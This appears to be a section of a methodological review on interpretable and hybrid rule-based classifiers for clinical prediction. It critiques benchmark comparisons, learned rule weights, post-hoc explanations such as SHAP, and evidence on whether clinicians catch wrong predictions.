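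The comparison included CatBoost, several language models and two networks with built-in logic. One was the logical neural network from the diabetes study. The other was the logic tensor network, which also gives logical statements degrees of truth and trains them by gradient descent.

One dataset covered 315 cancer patients with a catheter in a vein, 32 of whom developed a blood clot. The published accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to work out how many patients each method classified correctly. The test set had only four patients with a clot and 59 without one. (The figures for the two logical networks fit a test set with 58 patients without a clot.)

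| Method | Clots found (of 4) | False alarms | Accuracy | Average explanation rating (1–10) | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective architecture with GPT-4.1 | 1 | 5 | 87.3% | 8.3 | Doctors |
| CatBoost | 2 | 14 | 74.6% | 7.5 | Doctors |
| Logic tensor network | 2 | 28 | 51.6% | 7.8 | Language model |
| Logical neural network | 4 | 46 | 25.8% | 7.6 | Language model |
| Qwen3-235B, a language model | 4 | 50 | 20.6% | 8.3 | Doctors |

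A program that always answered "no clot" would have been 93.7% accurate, more than any method in the table. The reflective architecture's high accuracy came from rarely predicting a clot, and it missed three of the four clots. With only four clots, finding or missing one more changes sensitivity by 25 percentage points, so the ranking is very weak evidence about any of these methods.

The explanation ratings are also weak evidence about logical networks. Three doctors rated five of the methods, and a language model rated the rest, including both logical networks. Because logical networks and CatBoost do not produce prose, Qwen3-235B wrote explanations from their outputs, so their ratings partly reflect Qwen3-235B's writing.

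Qwen3-235B's results also undermine the argument that accuracy and good explanations go together. The model was wrong about 50 of 63 patients, yet its explanations scored as well as those of the most accurate method, and a fluent explanation can persuade a doctor of a wrong answer. In their wider results, Shao and colleagues report no direct correlation between predictive performance and explanation scores.

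On diabetes, the reported accuracy was 76.4% for the logic tensor network, 75.9% for CatBoost and 74.4% for the logical neural network. The test set should have had 83 patients, but no number of correct predictions out of 83 gives 76.4% or 74.4%, so the apparent tie is uncertain. On heart disease, the reflective architecture reached 74.6% and the other models shown above reached 60.1% or less. Answering "no" every time would have given 80%.

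In a larger test, on cardiovascular disease, the logical networks were about 68% accurate and CatBoost about 58%, but the gap may reflect a badly chosen cut-off for CatBoost more than a weakness in boosted trees. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 700 people with the disease and 700 without, in which CatBoost found 678 of the cases but also flagged 569 of the healthy people.

### Medical knowledge as extra inputs

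Medical knowledge can also improve a model without being written as rules. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) predicted which intensive care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. They started with 18 measurements, such as age, heart rate and urine output, then added information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary whose hierarchy lets a program recognise two conditions as kinds of the same disease.

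A separate program turned each patient's medical codes into 32 numbers that reflect the codes' positions in the hierarchy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also counted how many codes fell into each broad category. With both additions, the AUROC of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, rose from 0.73 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.75) to 0.77 (0.76 to 0.79). A neural network's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.76, and two other kinds of model also improved.

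Besides general medical knowledge, the extra inputs included each patient's diagnoses, which were not among the original 18 measurements. Giving the models a plain list of the same diagnosis codes, without the hierarchy, would show how much the medical knowledge added. The other measurements were taken on the first day, and some codes may describe problems that arose later.

Although AUROC rose, XGBoost's sensitivity at the cut-off used fell from 20% to 18%, so it identified a slightly smaller share of the patients who died. The medical knowledge also did not make the model easier to interpret. The 32 numbers have no known individual meanings, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues merged them into a single item when explaining predictions. A language model then wrote those explanations, and another language model scored them at 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a standard post-hoc explanation. Clinicians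 have not yet rated them.

### Why the number of patients matters

The amount of data and the quality of the rules help explain these mixed results. Rules limit the patterns a model can learn. This helps it avoid learning coincidences when there are few patients, but it also stops the model from learning real patterns that the experts left out.

Suppose a model's error rate is a + b/n, where n is the number of training patients, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b is larger for models that have more to learn. With invented numbers, a hybrid with sound rules might have an error rate of 0.22 + 1/n, a hybrid with partly wrong rules 0.30 + 1/n, and a flexible model with no rules 0.17 + 10/n.

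| Training patients | Sound rules | Partly wrong rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.0% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 30.5% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 30.1% | 18.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.0% | 30.0% | 17.1% |

The hybrid with sound rules leads up to 180 patients, and the one with partly wrong rules leads only up to about 70. After that, more patients barely help either hybrid, because most of the remaining error comes from what the rules leave out or get wrong. Adding rules during training would lower that error but also raise b, since the model would have more to learn.

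Several rule-based classifiers compared best when data were scarce. Knowledge-based networks had their largest lead on small sets of DNA sequences, and the rule programs of Medical Heuristic Learning led with ten training patients but trailed with 1,000. The psychiatric rules led with 325 notes. But Glauer and colleagues' program, which had to learn the rules as well as their weights, gave less robust results with less data, so expert constraints alone did not make it suitable for very small samples.

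Pretrained tabular models could remove the hybrids' main advantage. Like the hybrids, TabPFN has less to learn from a new dataset, because its earlier training taught it the patterns that tables usually contain. It needs no medical expert, and it did well on the hospital datasets of 289 to 1,741 patients. Hybrid classifiers therefore need to beat TabPFN on small datasets, as well as neural networks trained from scratch. None of the four studies of rules and medical knowledge described above compared its method with TabPFN.

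Experts may know things that artificial tables don't contain, such as that a pattern in one hospital's records comes from local practice, or what a rare disease looks like before any cases appear in the data. In tests on ordinary patients from the same hospital, such knowledge does little to raise a classifier's measured accuracy.

### Tables, images and free text

Rudin's argument applies best to tables because people have already done much of the interpretation. Doctors understand what a column labelled "blood glucose" measures, so an expert can write a rule about it. With a scan, a model has to find shapes and textures before any medical rule can apply. Neural networks are much better at this than hand-written rules, which is why NeuroSymAD uses one for brain scans.

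Free text falls between the two. Experts can write rules about phrases, but people describe the same thing in many ways. The psychiatric rules missed "residential treatment" as a sign of severe symptoms because the team had not seen the phrase in the training notes. They also misinterpreted some negations, such as "no operating under the influence", and in a few cases attributed a relative's history to the patient, as in "grandmother hospitalized".

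The success of those rules in 2017 is also weak evidence of how rules would compare with current language models. The neural network in that study learned from only 325 notes, while a current language model has already learned how people express negation and family relationships from huge amounts of other text. A system could sensibly use a language model to extract the facts and readable rules to combine them, although extraction errors could still lead the rules to wrong conclusions.

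### What a fair comparison needs

All the models should be tested on the same patients, with the same information available at the same time. Each patient's records should stay together in either the training set or the test set. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* did this and gave every model the same ten measurements. TabPFN had an average AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. The paper does not claim a clear winner because its sample was relatively small.

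Researchers should compare these classifiers with tuned boosted trees, a pretrained tabular model and logistic regression, as well as a random forest and a neural network. They should give each model a similar amount of tuning and choose all settings, including the cut-off and the rule base, without using the test patients' data.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many test patients. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of patients, with the hybrid alone right on 6% of all patients and the other model alone right on 4%, so the hybrid is two percentage points more accurate. With 200 test patients, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the other model could easily be better. The interval would exclude zero only with about 960 patients or more. Many of the gaps in this field are about two points, and many of the test sets have far fewer than 960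 patients.

Researchers should check calibration separately from AUROC. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a 2026 study of acute kidney injury, found that TabPFN's predicted risks agreed well with patients' outcomes. Several boosted-tree models ranked patients almost as well but gave less reliable risks. Hybrids need the same check because a weighted rule's score of 0.61 may not mean a 61% risk.

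The ranking of two models can reverse when they are tested at a second hospital. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on patients from the original source (0.964 to 0.890) and on patients from a different period (0.925 to 0.846), but XGBoost scored higher on outside patients (0.912 to 0.858). Judging from the published percentages, there were only 78 outside patients, and the intervals overlap, so XGBoost may not really be better. Still, the study doesn't support assuming that TabPFN's lead would carry over to another hospital. Rules based on established medicine might transfer better than patterns learned from one hospital's records, but the test with children on ventilators found only a tiny gain of this kind, in a unit that belonged to the same health system.

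Most hybrid studies do not compare the trained classifier with the same rules before training. Researchers could give every rule an equal weight, or use the experts' own weights, and test that version on the same patients. The difference in accuracy would show what training added. In the psychiatric study, the untrained rules scored eight points higher than the trained ones. If the two versions perform equally well, a hospital could use the untrained one, which is simpler, and would not have to explain where the learned weights came from.

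## What the learned weights explain and where they mislead

A doctor who doubts a prediction from a weighted rule base can look up which rules applied to the patient and how much each added to the score. If a rule makes no medical sense, the doctor can change its weight or delete it. This works only if the program applies the rules as printed, which soft thresholds can prevent. The prediction must also come from the rules themselves, which is doubtful when a separate selector chooses among them for each patient.

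A random forest also consists of rules, but far too many to read. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, trained a forest of 100 trees on 668 women from the Pima diabetes data. It contained 11,106 rules with 102,584 conditions. At ten seconds per rule, reading it once would take about 31 hours. Their program, OptExplain, reduced the forest to six rules with one condition each:

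| Condition | Supports | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Family history score at most 0.7 | No diabetes | 30 |
| Glucose at most 130 | No diabetes | 23 |
| Glucose at most 157.5 | No diabetes | 21 |
| BMI above 28.7 | Diabetes | 30 |
| Age above 27.5 | Diabetes | 22 |
| Glucose above 122.5 | Diabetes | 20 |

The classifier predicts whichever side has the larger total weight. The 52-year-old woman from the earlier example, with a glucose of 165 and a BMI of 29, meets all three conditions for diabetes, and their weights total 72. The other side totals at most 30, so the classifier predicts diabetes.

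Six rules are few enough to check by hand, which exposes a fault. If a woman is 28 or older, with a BMI above 28.7 and a family history score above 0.7, the total for diabetes is at least 52 and the total against it is at most 44. The rules therefore predict diabetes even if her glucose is only 80. A doctor could correct this by raising the weight of "glucose at most 130" from 23 to 32, which makes the totals 52 for diabetes and 53 against.

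The same edit also changes the predictions for some younger women. For a 25-year-old with the same BMI and family history and a glucose of 125, the totals change from 50 against 44 to 50 against 53. In a model this small, a reader can work out such side effects before making the edit.

### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose one rule applies to patients who take a statin, another applies to patients with a recorded diagnosis of high cholesterol, and these are exactly the same patients. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the score. If the best sum is 1.2, the weights could be 0.6 and 0.6, 1.2 and 0, or even 4.2 and −3, and the predictions would be identical.

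When a rule for a diagnosis and a rule for statin use apply to the same patients, gradient descent gives both weights the same correction at every step, so the gap between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.2 and 0.6, for example, end at 0.4 and 0.8. Because the gap comes from the starting values, the final weights don't show that one finding matters twice as much as the other, though a doctor might read them that way. The split affects predictions if another hospital prescribes statins without recording the diagnosis, because only one of the rules then applies.

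Findings that merely overlap cause a milder version of this problem, which can also affect whole models. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a "Rashomon quartet", four models of different kinds that predict equally well but imply entirely different relationships in the same data.

Weights also depend on the units of their inputs. Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the score for each mg/dL of glucose and 0.1 for each point of BMI, so BMI seems to matter more. If glucose is measured in mmol/L instead, where one unit equals 18 mg/dL, its weight becomes 0.72. Glucose then seems to matter about seven times as much as BMI, even though the model's predictions are the same.

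Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its measurement gives a fairer comparison. With spreads of 30 mg/dL for glucose and 6 points for BMI, the results are 1.2 and 0.6. But the spread depends on the patients. In an obesity clinic where BMI varies by only 3 points, the BMI result would fall to 0.3 even though the model had not changed.

Training can also change what an intermediate concept means without changing its name. Suppose a rule base infers "dehydration" from a dry mouth and low blood pressure, then uses it to predict kidney injury. As in a knowledge-based artificial neural network, each condition has a weight of 4 and a bias of 6 is subtracted from the total, so a patient with low blood pressure alone scores σ(4 − 6) = 0.12 for dehydration.

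The network also has an added link from "over 75" to "dehydration", which starts with a weight close to zero. If older patients have more kidney injuries, training may raise this weight to 3. An 80-year-old with low blood pressure and no dry mouth would then score σ(4 + 3 − 6) = 0.73 for "dehydration". This change may improve the predictions of kidney injury, but a nurse who sees the score might give fluids to a patient who doesn't need them.

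*Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* argues that training changes these networks in small steps and is unlikely to restructure them fundamentally. Even so, one added condition was enough to make the "dehydration" unit a poor match for its name. If the records include doctors' own diagnoses of dehydration, comparing them with the unit's output would expose the change.

### Asthma and pneumonia

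A clearly named weight can still reflect how hospitals treated patients rather than how dangerous a disease is. The best-known example comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in that project. A less accurate program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

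The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that caused the pattern.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired that fault, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what other faults the networks contained. The networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women if those patients had also received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead.

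Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 of the project's patients with a generalised additive model, which calculates

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. Each f is a learned curve that a doctor can view as a graph and redraw. Ten other terms each combine two measurements. The model's AUROC on the test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

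The graphs showed the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original team had not recognised. Other graphs reflected how staff ordered and recorded tests. Patients with no blood urea result had a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant "normal" or "not measured".

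Whether such a term is a fault depends on how people use the model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) points out that an insurer would predict deaths more accurately with the asthma effect included, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should not rely on it. Caruana also warns that leaving asthma out of the data does not solve the problem. Related measurements, such as wheezing, would probably absorb part of the effect, making it harder to notice.

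### What an edit does to the rest of the model

Keeping asthma in the data during training and editing its term afterwards is safer. In an example from *GAM Changer* (2021), which introduces an editor for these models, a doctor deletes the asthma effect, which raises its score from −0.2 to 0. An asthma patient's predicted risk of 10% then rises to 12%, and the other curves stay the same.

Asthma probably raises the risk when treatment is slow, but the data include too few such cases to show by how much. Setting its weight to zero does not estimate the true effect. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) made this edit with a physician in *Interpretability, Then What?* and call it a conservative step that may need further adjustment.

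The edit may also remove only part of the treatment effect. Suppose early treatment lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease, and training splits this into −0.2 for asthma and −0.3 for lung disease. Deleting the asthma term leaves the −0.3 in place. Retraining without asthma could make the problem worse, because the lung disease term might absorb some of the missing −0.2. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing a measurement and retraining changes the curves of correlated measurements.

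Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is safe. The pneumonia model predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for patients 30 years younger, perhaps because there were so few patients over 100. Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for this group to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit added two false alarms among the 5,000 patients used to check it, which lowered accuracy by only 0.0004. But it affected only 28 patients, so the false alarms were 7% of that group, in which women were overrepresented. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) makes a similar point about edits that correct faults caused by missing data, which barely change overall accuracy but can be critical for the few patients they affect.

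Editing a learned risk curve can also remove a real pattern. In a model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk went up and down as the breathing rate rose above normal. A straight line would have removed these fluctuations, but also a plateau at rates typical of asthma and bronchiolitis, which seldom require treatment for sepsis. Wang and colleagues instead made the smallest changes that would stop the curve from falling.

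One data scientist who tried the editor worried that people could add "whatever relationship they want". An edited term no longer reflects only the data, so readers need to know who changed it and why. The editor keeps a history of changes for this purpose.

### Explaining an accurate model afterwards

A hospital could instead keep a neural network or random forest and add post-hoc explanations. LIME approximates the model near one patient with a weighted sum, while Anchors produces an if-then rule for the prediction. SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide a prediction among the patient's measurements.

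SHAP needs other patients for comparison. The small neural network gives the 52-year-old woman in the earlier example a score of 0.623, and gives 0.330 to a comparison patient with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 32. Changing the comparison patient's glucose to the woman's value of 165 raises the score by 0.278 if the BMI is still 32, and by 0.274 if the BMI has already been changed to her value of 29. The contribution of glucose is the average of the two increases, 0.276. BMI contributes the rest of the difference between the two patients' scores, about 0.02.

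If the comparison patient has a glucose of 180 instead, the woman's glucose contributes −0.063, so the same measurement now counts against diabetes. SHAP therefore averages over a sample of comparison patients, often 100, and a new random sample can change the result.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary between runs. They explained each prediction five times, changing the comparison sample but not the model or the patient. For a neural network on 392 patients from the Pima data, the three most important measurements differed between runs by more than a reference level, based on partly random rankings, in 30% of comparisons. The top-ranked measurement stayed the same about 96% of the time. On a loan dataset of 45,000 people, however, the top-ranked input changed in 43% of comparisons.

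Using cluster averages as the comparison patients made the runs agree much more closely, but in many cases it moved the results further from those calculated with all the training data, so an explanation can be repeatable without being accurate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds that in a complex model, age can count in favour of an outcome for one person and against it for someone of almost the same age. A doctor can therefore learn little from one patient's SHAP values about how the model uses age in general. A rule base with fixed weights avoids both problems, because a rule's contribution is the same in every run and for every patient who meets its conditions to the same degree.

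In *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results*, Luo (2016) explained a model's predictions without analysing the model. The model combined 12 groups of decision trees to predict type 2 diabetes within a year, with an AUROC of 0.884. A separate program learned if-then rules from the same patient records, and when the model predicts diabetes, the doctor sees the rules that match the patient. One rule predicts diabetes for patients with a BMI of at least 35 and a recent prescription for an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug.

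The program found 178,814 rules. After Luo removed redundant rules and a diabetes specialist excluded measurement values with no plausible link to diabetes, 415 remained. Of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would develop diabetes, 87.4% matched at least one rule. These patients matched an average of 41.7 rules each, many of them nearly identical.

The 87.4% measures how often a matching rule existed, which does not show whether the rule described the model's reasoning. Two models that flagged the same patient for different reasons would receive the same explanation. The specialist's review also removed the rules most likely to expose a fault. If the model had learned something like the asthma effect, the review would have removed it from the explanations but not from the model.

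Such rules can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Only 44.8% of the patients the model flagged received a diagnosis in the following year. Many of the others probably matched a rule too, but Luo reports how many patients the rules cover only for those who did develop diabetes. Some rules reflect contact with doctors, and one requires at least 11 visits in three years. Patients who visit often have more chances to be tested, so the visits may lead to the diagnosis without affecting the disease.

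OptExplain's six rules do come from the model they explain, so Zhang and colleagues could measure their fidelity, the share of patients for whom the rules and the forest agree. Fidelity was 92% on 100 test patients. The forest and the rules were both 80% accurate, so each was right about four of the eight patients on whom they disagreed. For those eight, the rules explain a prediction that the forest did not make. In a further test with ten random splits, fidelity averaged 86% to 88%, depending on how strongly the program favoured short explanations.

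The rules and the forest may agree for different reasons. The six rules predict diabetes for some women with a glucose of 80, but a reader cannot tell from the rules whether the forest does too.

### Checks that make weights more trustworthy

Refitting a model on resampled patients shows which weights depend on chance. In a bootstrap sample, a program draws patients at random from the original data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (2026) describes a check with 100 such samples of 165 patients. A measurement counted as stable if it met three criteria:

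- It ranked among the ten most important in at least 90% of the samples.
- Its importance varied by less than 30%.
- It pointed in the same direction in at least 85% of the samples.

All five leading measurements met the criteria. Researchers could apply the same criteria to rule weights, although ranking in the top ten means little in a model with only 12 rules.

Resampling can also be part of training. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples, then penalised a final network for departing from their predictions. On data from 4,434 people in the Framingham heart study, the average gap between the final network's predictions and the median of the 200 was 0.057, compared with 0.088 for an ordinary network. AUROC hardly changed. The method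 works for any model that gradient descent can train, so it could also suit hybrids. But it stabilises only the predictions, so the statin and cholesterol rules could still share their weight in any proportion.

The list of rules can also change from one random split of the data to another. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, measure the overlap between two lists as twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both. Two lists of nine rules that share four have an overlap of 8/18 = 0.44. On a non-medical dataset, they built nine rules from each of five random splits. None of RuleFit's rules appeared in all five lists. Their method, which balances stability and accuracy, kept four rules in all five and explained 83% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 85% for RuleFit.

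Liu and Mazumder treat 15 to 20 rules as the most a person can manage. A shorter list also has fewer overlapping rules that split weight between them. But a program that must choose between two overlapping rules may drop either one, so a finding missing from the list may still be medically important.

Fixing the signs of weights in advance, for example by requiring that high glucose never lowers the risk of diabetes, rules out splits such as 4.2 and −3. But doctors should look at the unrestricted weights first. If the pneumonia team had banned a negative weight for asthma, training would probably have set the weight to zero, and nobody would have noticed the effect of treatment. A single sign also doesn't suit measurements such as body temperature, where both low and high values are dangerous.

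To find out whether a model needs a rule, researchers should delete it and test the predictions again, both with and without retraining. Suppose the cholesterol rule has a weight of 0.8 and the statin rule 0.4, and deleting the cholesterol rule changes many predictions. If retraining then raises the statin weight to 1.2 and restores the predictions exactly, either rule could replace the other. Researchers should report results for the patients to whom the deleted rule applied, as well as for all patients.

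The asthma effect would probably pass the resampling and removal tests. It would recur in most bootstrap samples, and deleting it would probably make predictions for the test patients slightly worse, because those patients had received the same care as the training patients. A reader has to know how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma to recognise the effect as a fault.

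## How clinicians and regulators treat rule-based explanations

A readable rule protects patients only if clinicians notice when it is wrong. A doctor in a hurry might glance at the rule and accept the prediction. Studies of explanations often merge three outcomes that need separate evidence:

- Clinicians like the explanation, or prefer it to another kind.
- They understand it well enough to work out what the model would do for another patient.
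- They make better decisions with it than without it, including when the model is wrong.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Four asked clinicians how well they understood the system, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a test.

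### What clinicians said about weighted rules

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed clinicians weighted rules and two other kinds of explanation. They interviewed six women and five men with two to 30 years of experience, working in the Netherlands in fields including general practice, cancer care, radiology and surgery. Each interview lasted about half an hour and also covered AI in healthcare more generally.

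The clinicians received an information sheet about an invented group of intensive care patients. For one patient, with values X1 = 4, X2 = 9, X3 = 2 and X5 = 7, the sheet explained the prediction with SHAP scores and a counterfactual (a small change to the patient's measurements that would reverse the prediction). It also showed four weighted rules.

| Rule | Predicts | Weight | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
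| X1 below 8 and X2 above 2 | Survival | 1.0 | Yes |
| X1 above 3 and X3 below 3 | Survival | 0.3 | Yes |
| X3 above 1 and X5 above 6 | Death | 0.7 | Yes |
| X1 below 3 and X5 above 3 | Survival | 0.3 | No |

The weights total 1.3 for survival and 0.7 for death, so the rules predict survival. The clinicians saw rules that contradicted each other, but Röber and colleagues report no comments about the conflict or the weights. The measurements deliberately had no medical names, so nobody could judge whether 0.7 was too much weight for the third rule, which may explain the lack of comments.

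The sheet also compared explanations of different models. According to the counterfactual, the other model would predict death if X1 fell to 2 and X3 rose to 5. With those values, the weighted rules still predict survival by 1.3 to 0.7.

In general, the clinicians found rules similar to their own reasoning. They said that seeing how a prediction came about made it more believable and gave them a sense of control. One thought a simple model should always be the first choice, and a complex model should be used only if the simple one was not good enough. Two warned that a long list of rules might be too complicated to use on the spot. The clinicians liked SHAP scores for their simplicity, and Röber and colleagues suggest using the scores for quick decisions and rules for detailed analysis or audits.

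About a third of the clinicians said trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification. They compared this to trusting laboratory results without knowing exactly how the equipment works. For them, good validation may matter more than readable rules. About half wanted to know more about the model's background, such as the data behind it, and several wanted to see how certain each prediction was.

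These interviews are evidence of what 11 volunteer clinicians liked. Röber and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians understood the rules or made better decisions with them.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real cases with three explanations:

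- SHAP scores for a boosted-tree model.
- A small decision tree that a program called AraucanaXAI fitted to the same model's behaviour near that patient. Its branches can be written as if-then rules.
- A Bayesian network, a separate readable model that connects findings and outcomes through probabilities.

The tree was a post-hoc explanation, and its rules had no learned weights. It matched the boosted trees' prediction in 48 of the 50 cases.

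The clinicians preferred SHAP overall. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their answers. Emergency specialists chose SHAP in 44% of theirs and the tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine. Two clinicians who talked through their reasoning as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each tree.

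Clinicians generally gave higher usefulness ratings to explanations they found clearer, but for the tree, the correlation between the two ratings among emergency specialists was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. The clinicians also differed widely in what they found clear, even when two of them rated the same cases.

Most worryingly, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

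Some features of the study may have raised that figure. Every clinician saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which could have built trust. A prediction also counted as wrong when it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and many of these cases seemed borderline. The study cannot show whether the explanations increased agreement, because nobody reviewed predictions without them. It also cannot show whether the tree made clinicians more careful than SHAP did, because they saw all three explanations before answering.

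### Experiments that measured decisions

The largest of these experiments tested image highlights rather than rules. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, reviewed their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

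Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI and six with it, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

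| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The highlights did reveal the fault, because they pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

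These figures also suggest how often a model could be biased before it lowered accuracy overall. If a share p of its predictions were biased, predictions alone would change accuracy by 2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p points, which is zero when p is about 20%. With explanations, the break-even point is about 33%. Both estimates are rough because the intervals are wide.

Written rules might help clinicians notice a model's mistakes better than highlights do. A highlight shows which part of the input influenced the model, but the clinician has to guess why. If a rule linked low bone density to pneumonia, the clinician could read the mistake in the rule itself. But recognizing it as a mistake would still take time and medical knowledge, so whether rules help more than highlights needs to be tested separately.

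Newer evidence on image highlights is similar. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlights. The gain from highlights was not statistically significant. The study that the review considers most rigorous had 118 participants and found clear differences between explanations in understanding, trust and satisfaction. Its participants were not medical experts, so their ratings may differ from clinicians'.

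An experiment's result can also depend on whether participants see any wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports improved accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice. In such a test, an explanation would look helpful even if it only made people more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. Most of the 45 studies used images or video, so these counts are weak evidence about rules based on laboratory results and medical history.

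The closest evidence on rules is a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that compared rule-based and example-based explanations. According to Röber and colleagues, the explanations did not help participants identify incorrect predictions.

None of these studies directly tested whether seeing a hybrid classifier's rules and weights helps clinicians reject its faulty predictions. Such a test would use a classifier with a known fault, such as a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. One group of clinicians would see the rules and weights along with the predictions, and another would see only the predictions. Researchers could then count how often each group rejected faulty predictions and how often it rejected good ones. Clinicians have graded rules during model development, but they had time to think about each rule and no patient waiting.

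### A point score that hospitals use

The studies of hybrid classifiers described so far used existing data or simulations. None was a prospective trial, in which clinicians use a system on new patients while researchers follow the results.

Simple point scores have gone further into clinical use. GRACE is one example. Another is 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in hospital patients and is closer in design to a hybrid than GRACE is. Some seizures have no visible signs, so doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, and the score helps doctors decide how long to continue.

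Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, give the points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Previous or suspected seizure | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
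| A repeating pattern, with one exception, faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

A patient with a previous seizure and isolated discharges scores 2, for a predicted seizure risk of 27%. The published risks fit the formula

risk = σ(score − 3),

which gives 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. The score is therefore a logistic regression with weights rounded to whole numbers, and each finding acts as a rule with one condition. Specialists had already defined the EEG patterns, and a machine-learning method called RiskSLIM set the points using 5,427 recordings. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes building a customised seizure score with Massachusetts General Hospital under practical constraints. Under a broad definition, 2HELPS2B is itself a hybrid classifier, though a very small one.

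Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six centres. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 in the original data. The observed risks were somewhat higher than predicted, at 15%, 34% and 55% for scores of 1, 2 and 3. Struck and colleagues also recommended using the score from the first hour of recording to decide how long to record in total, with one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more.

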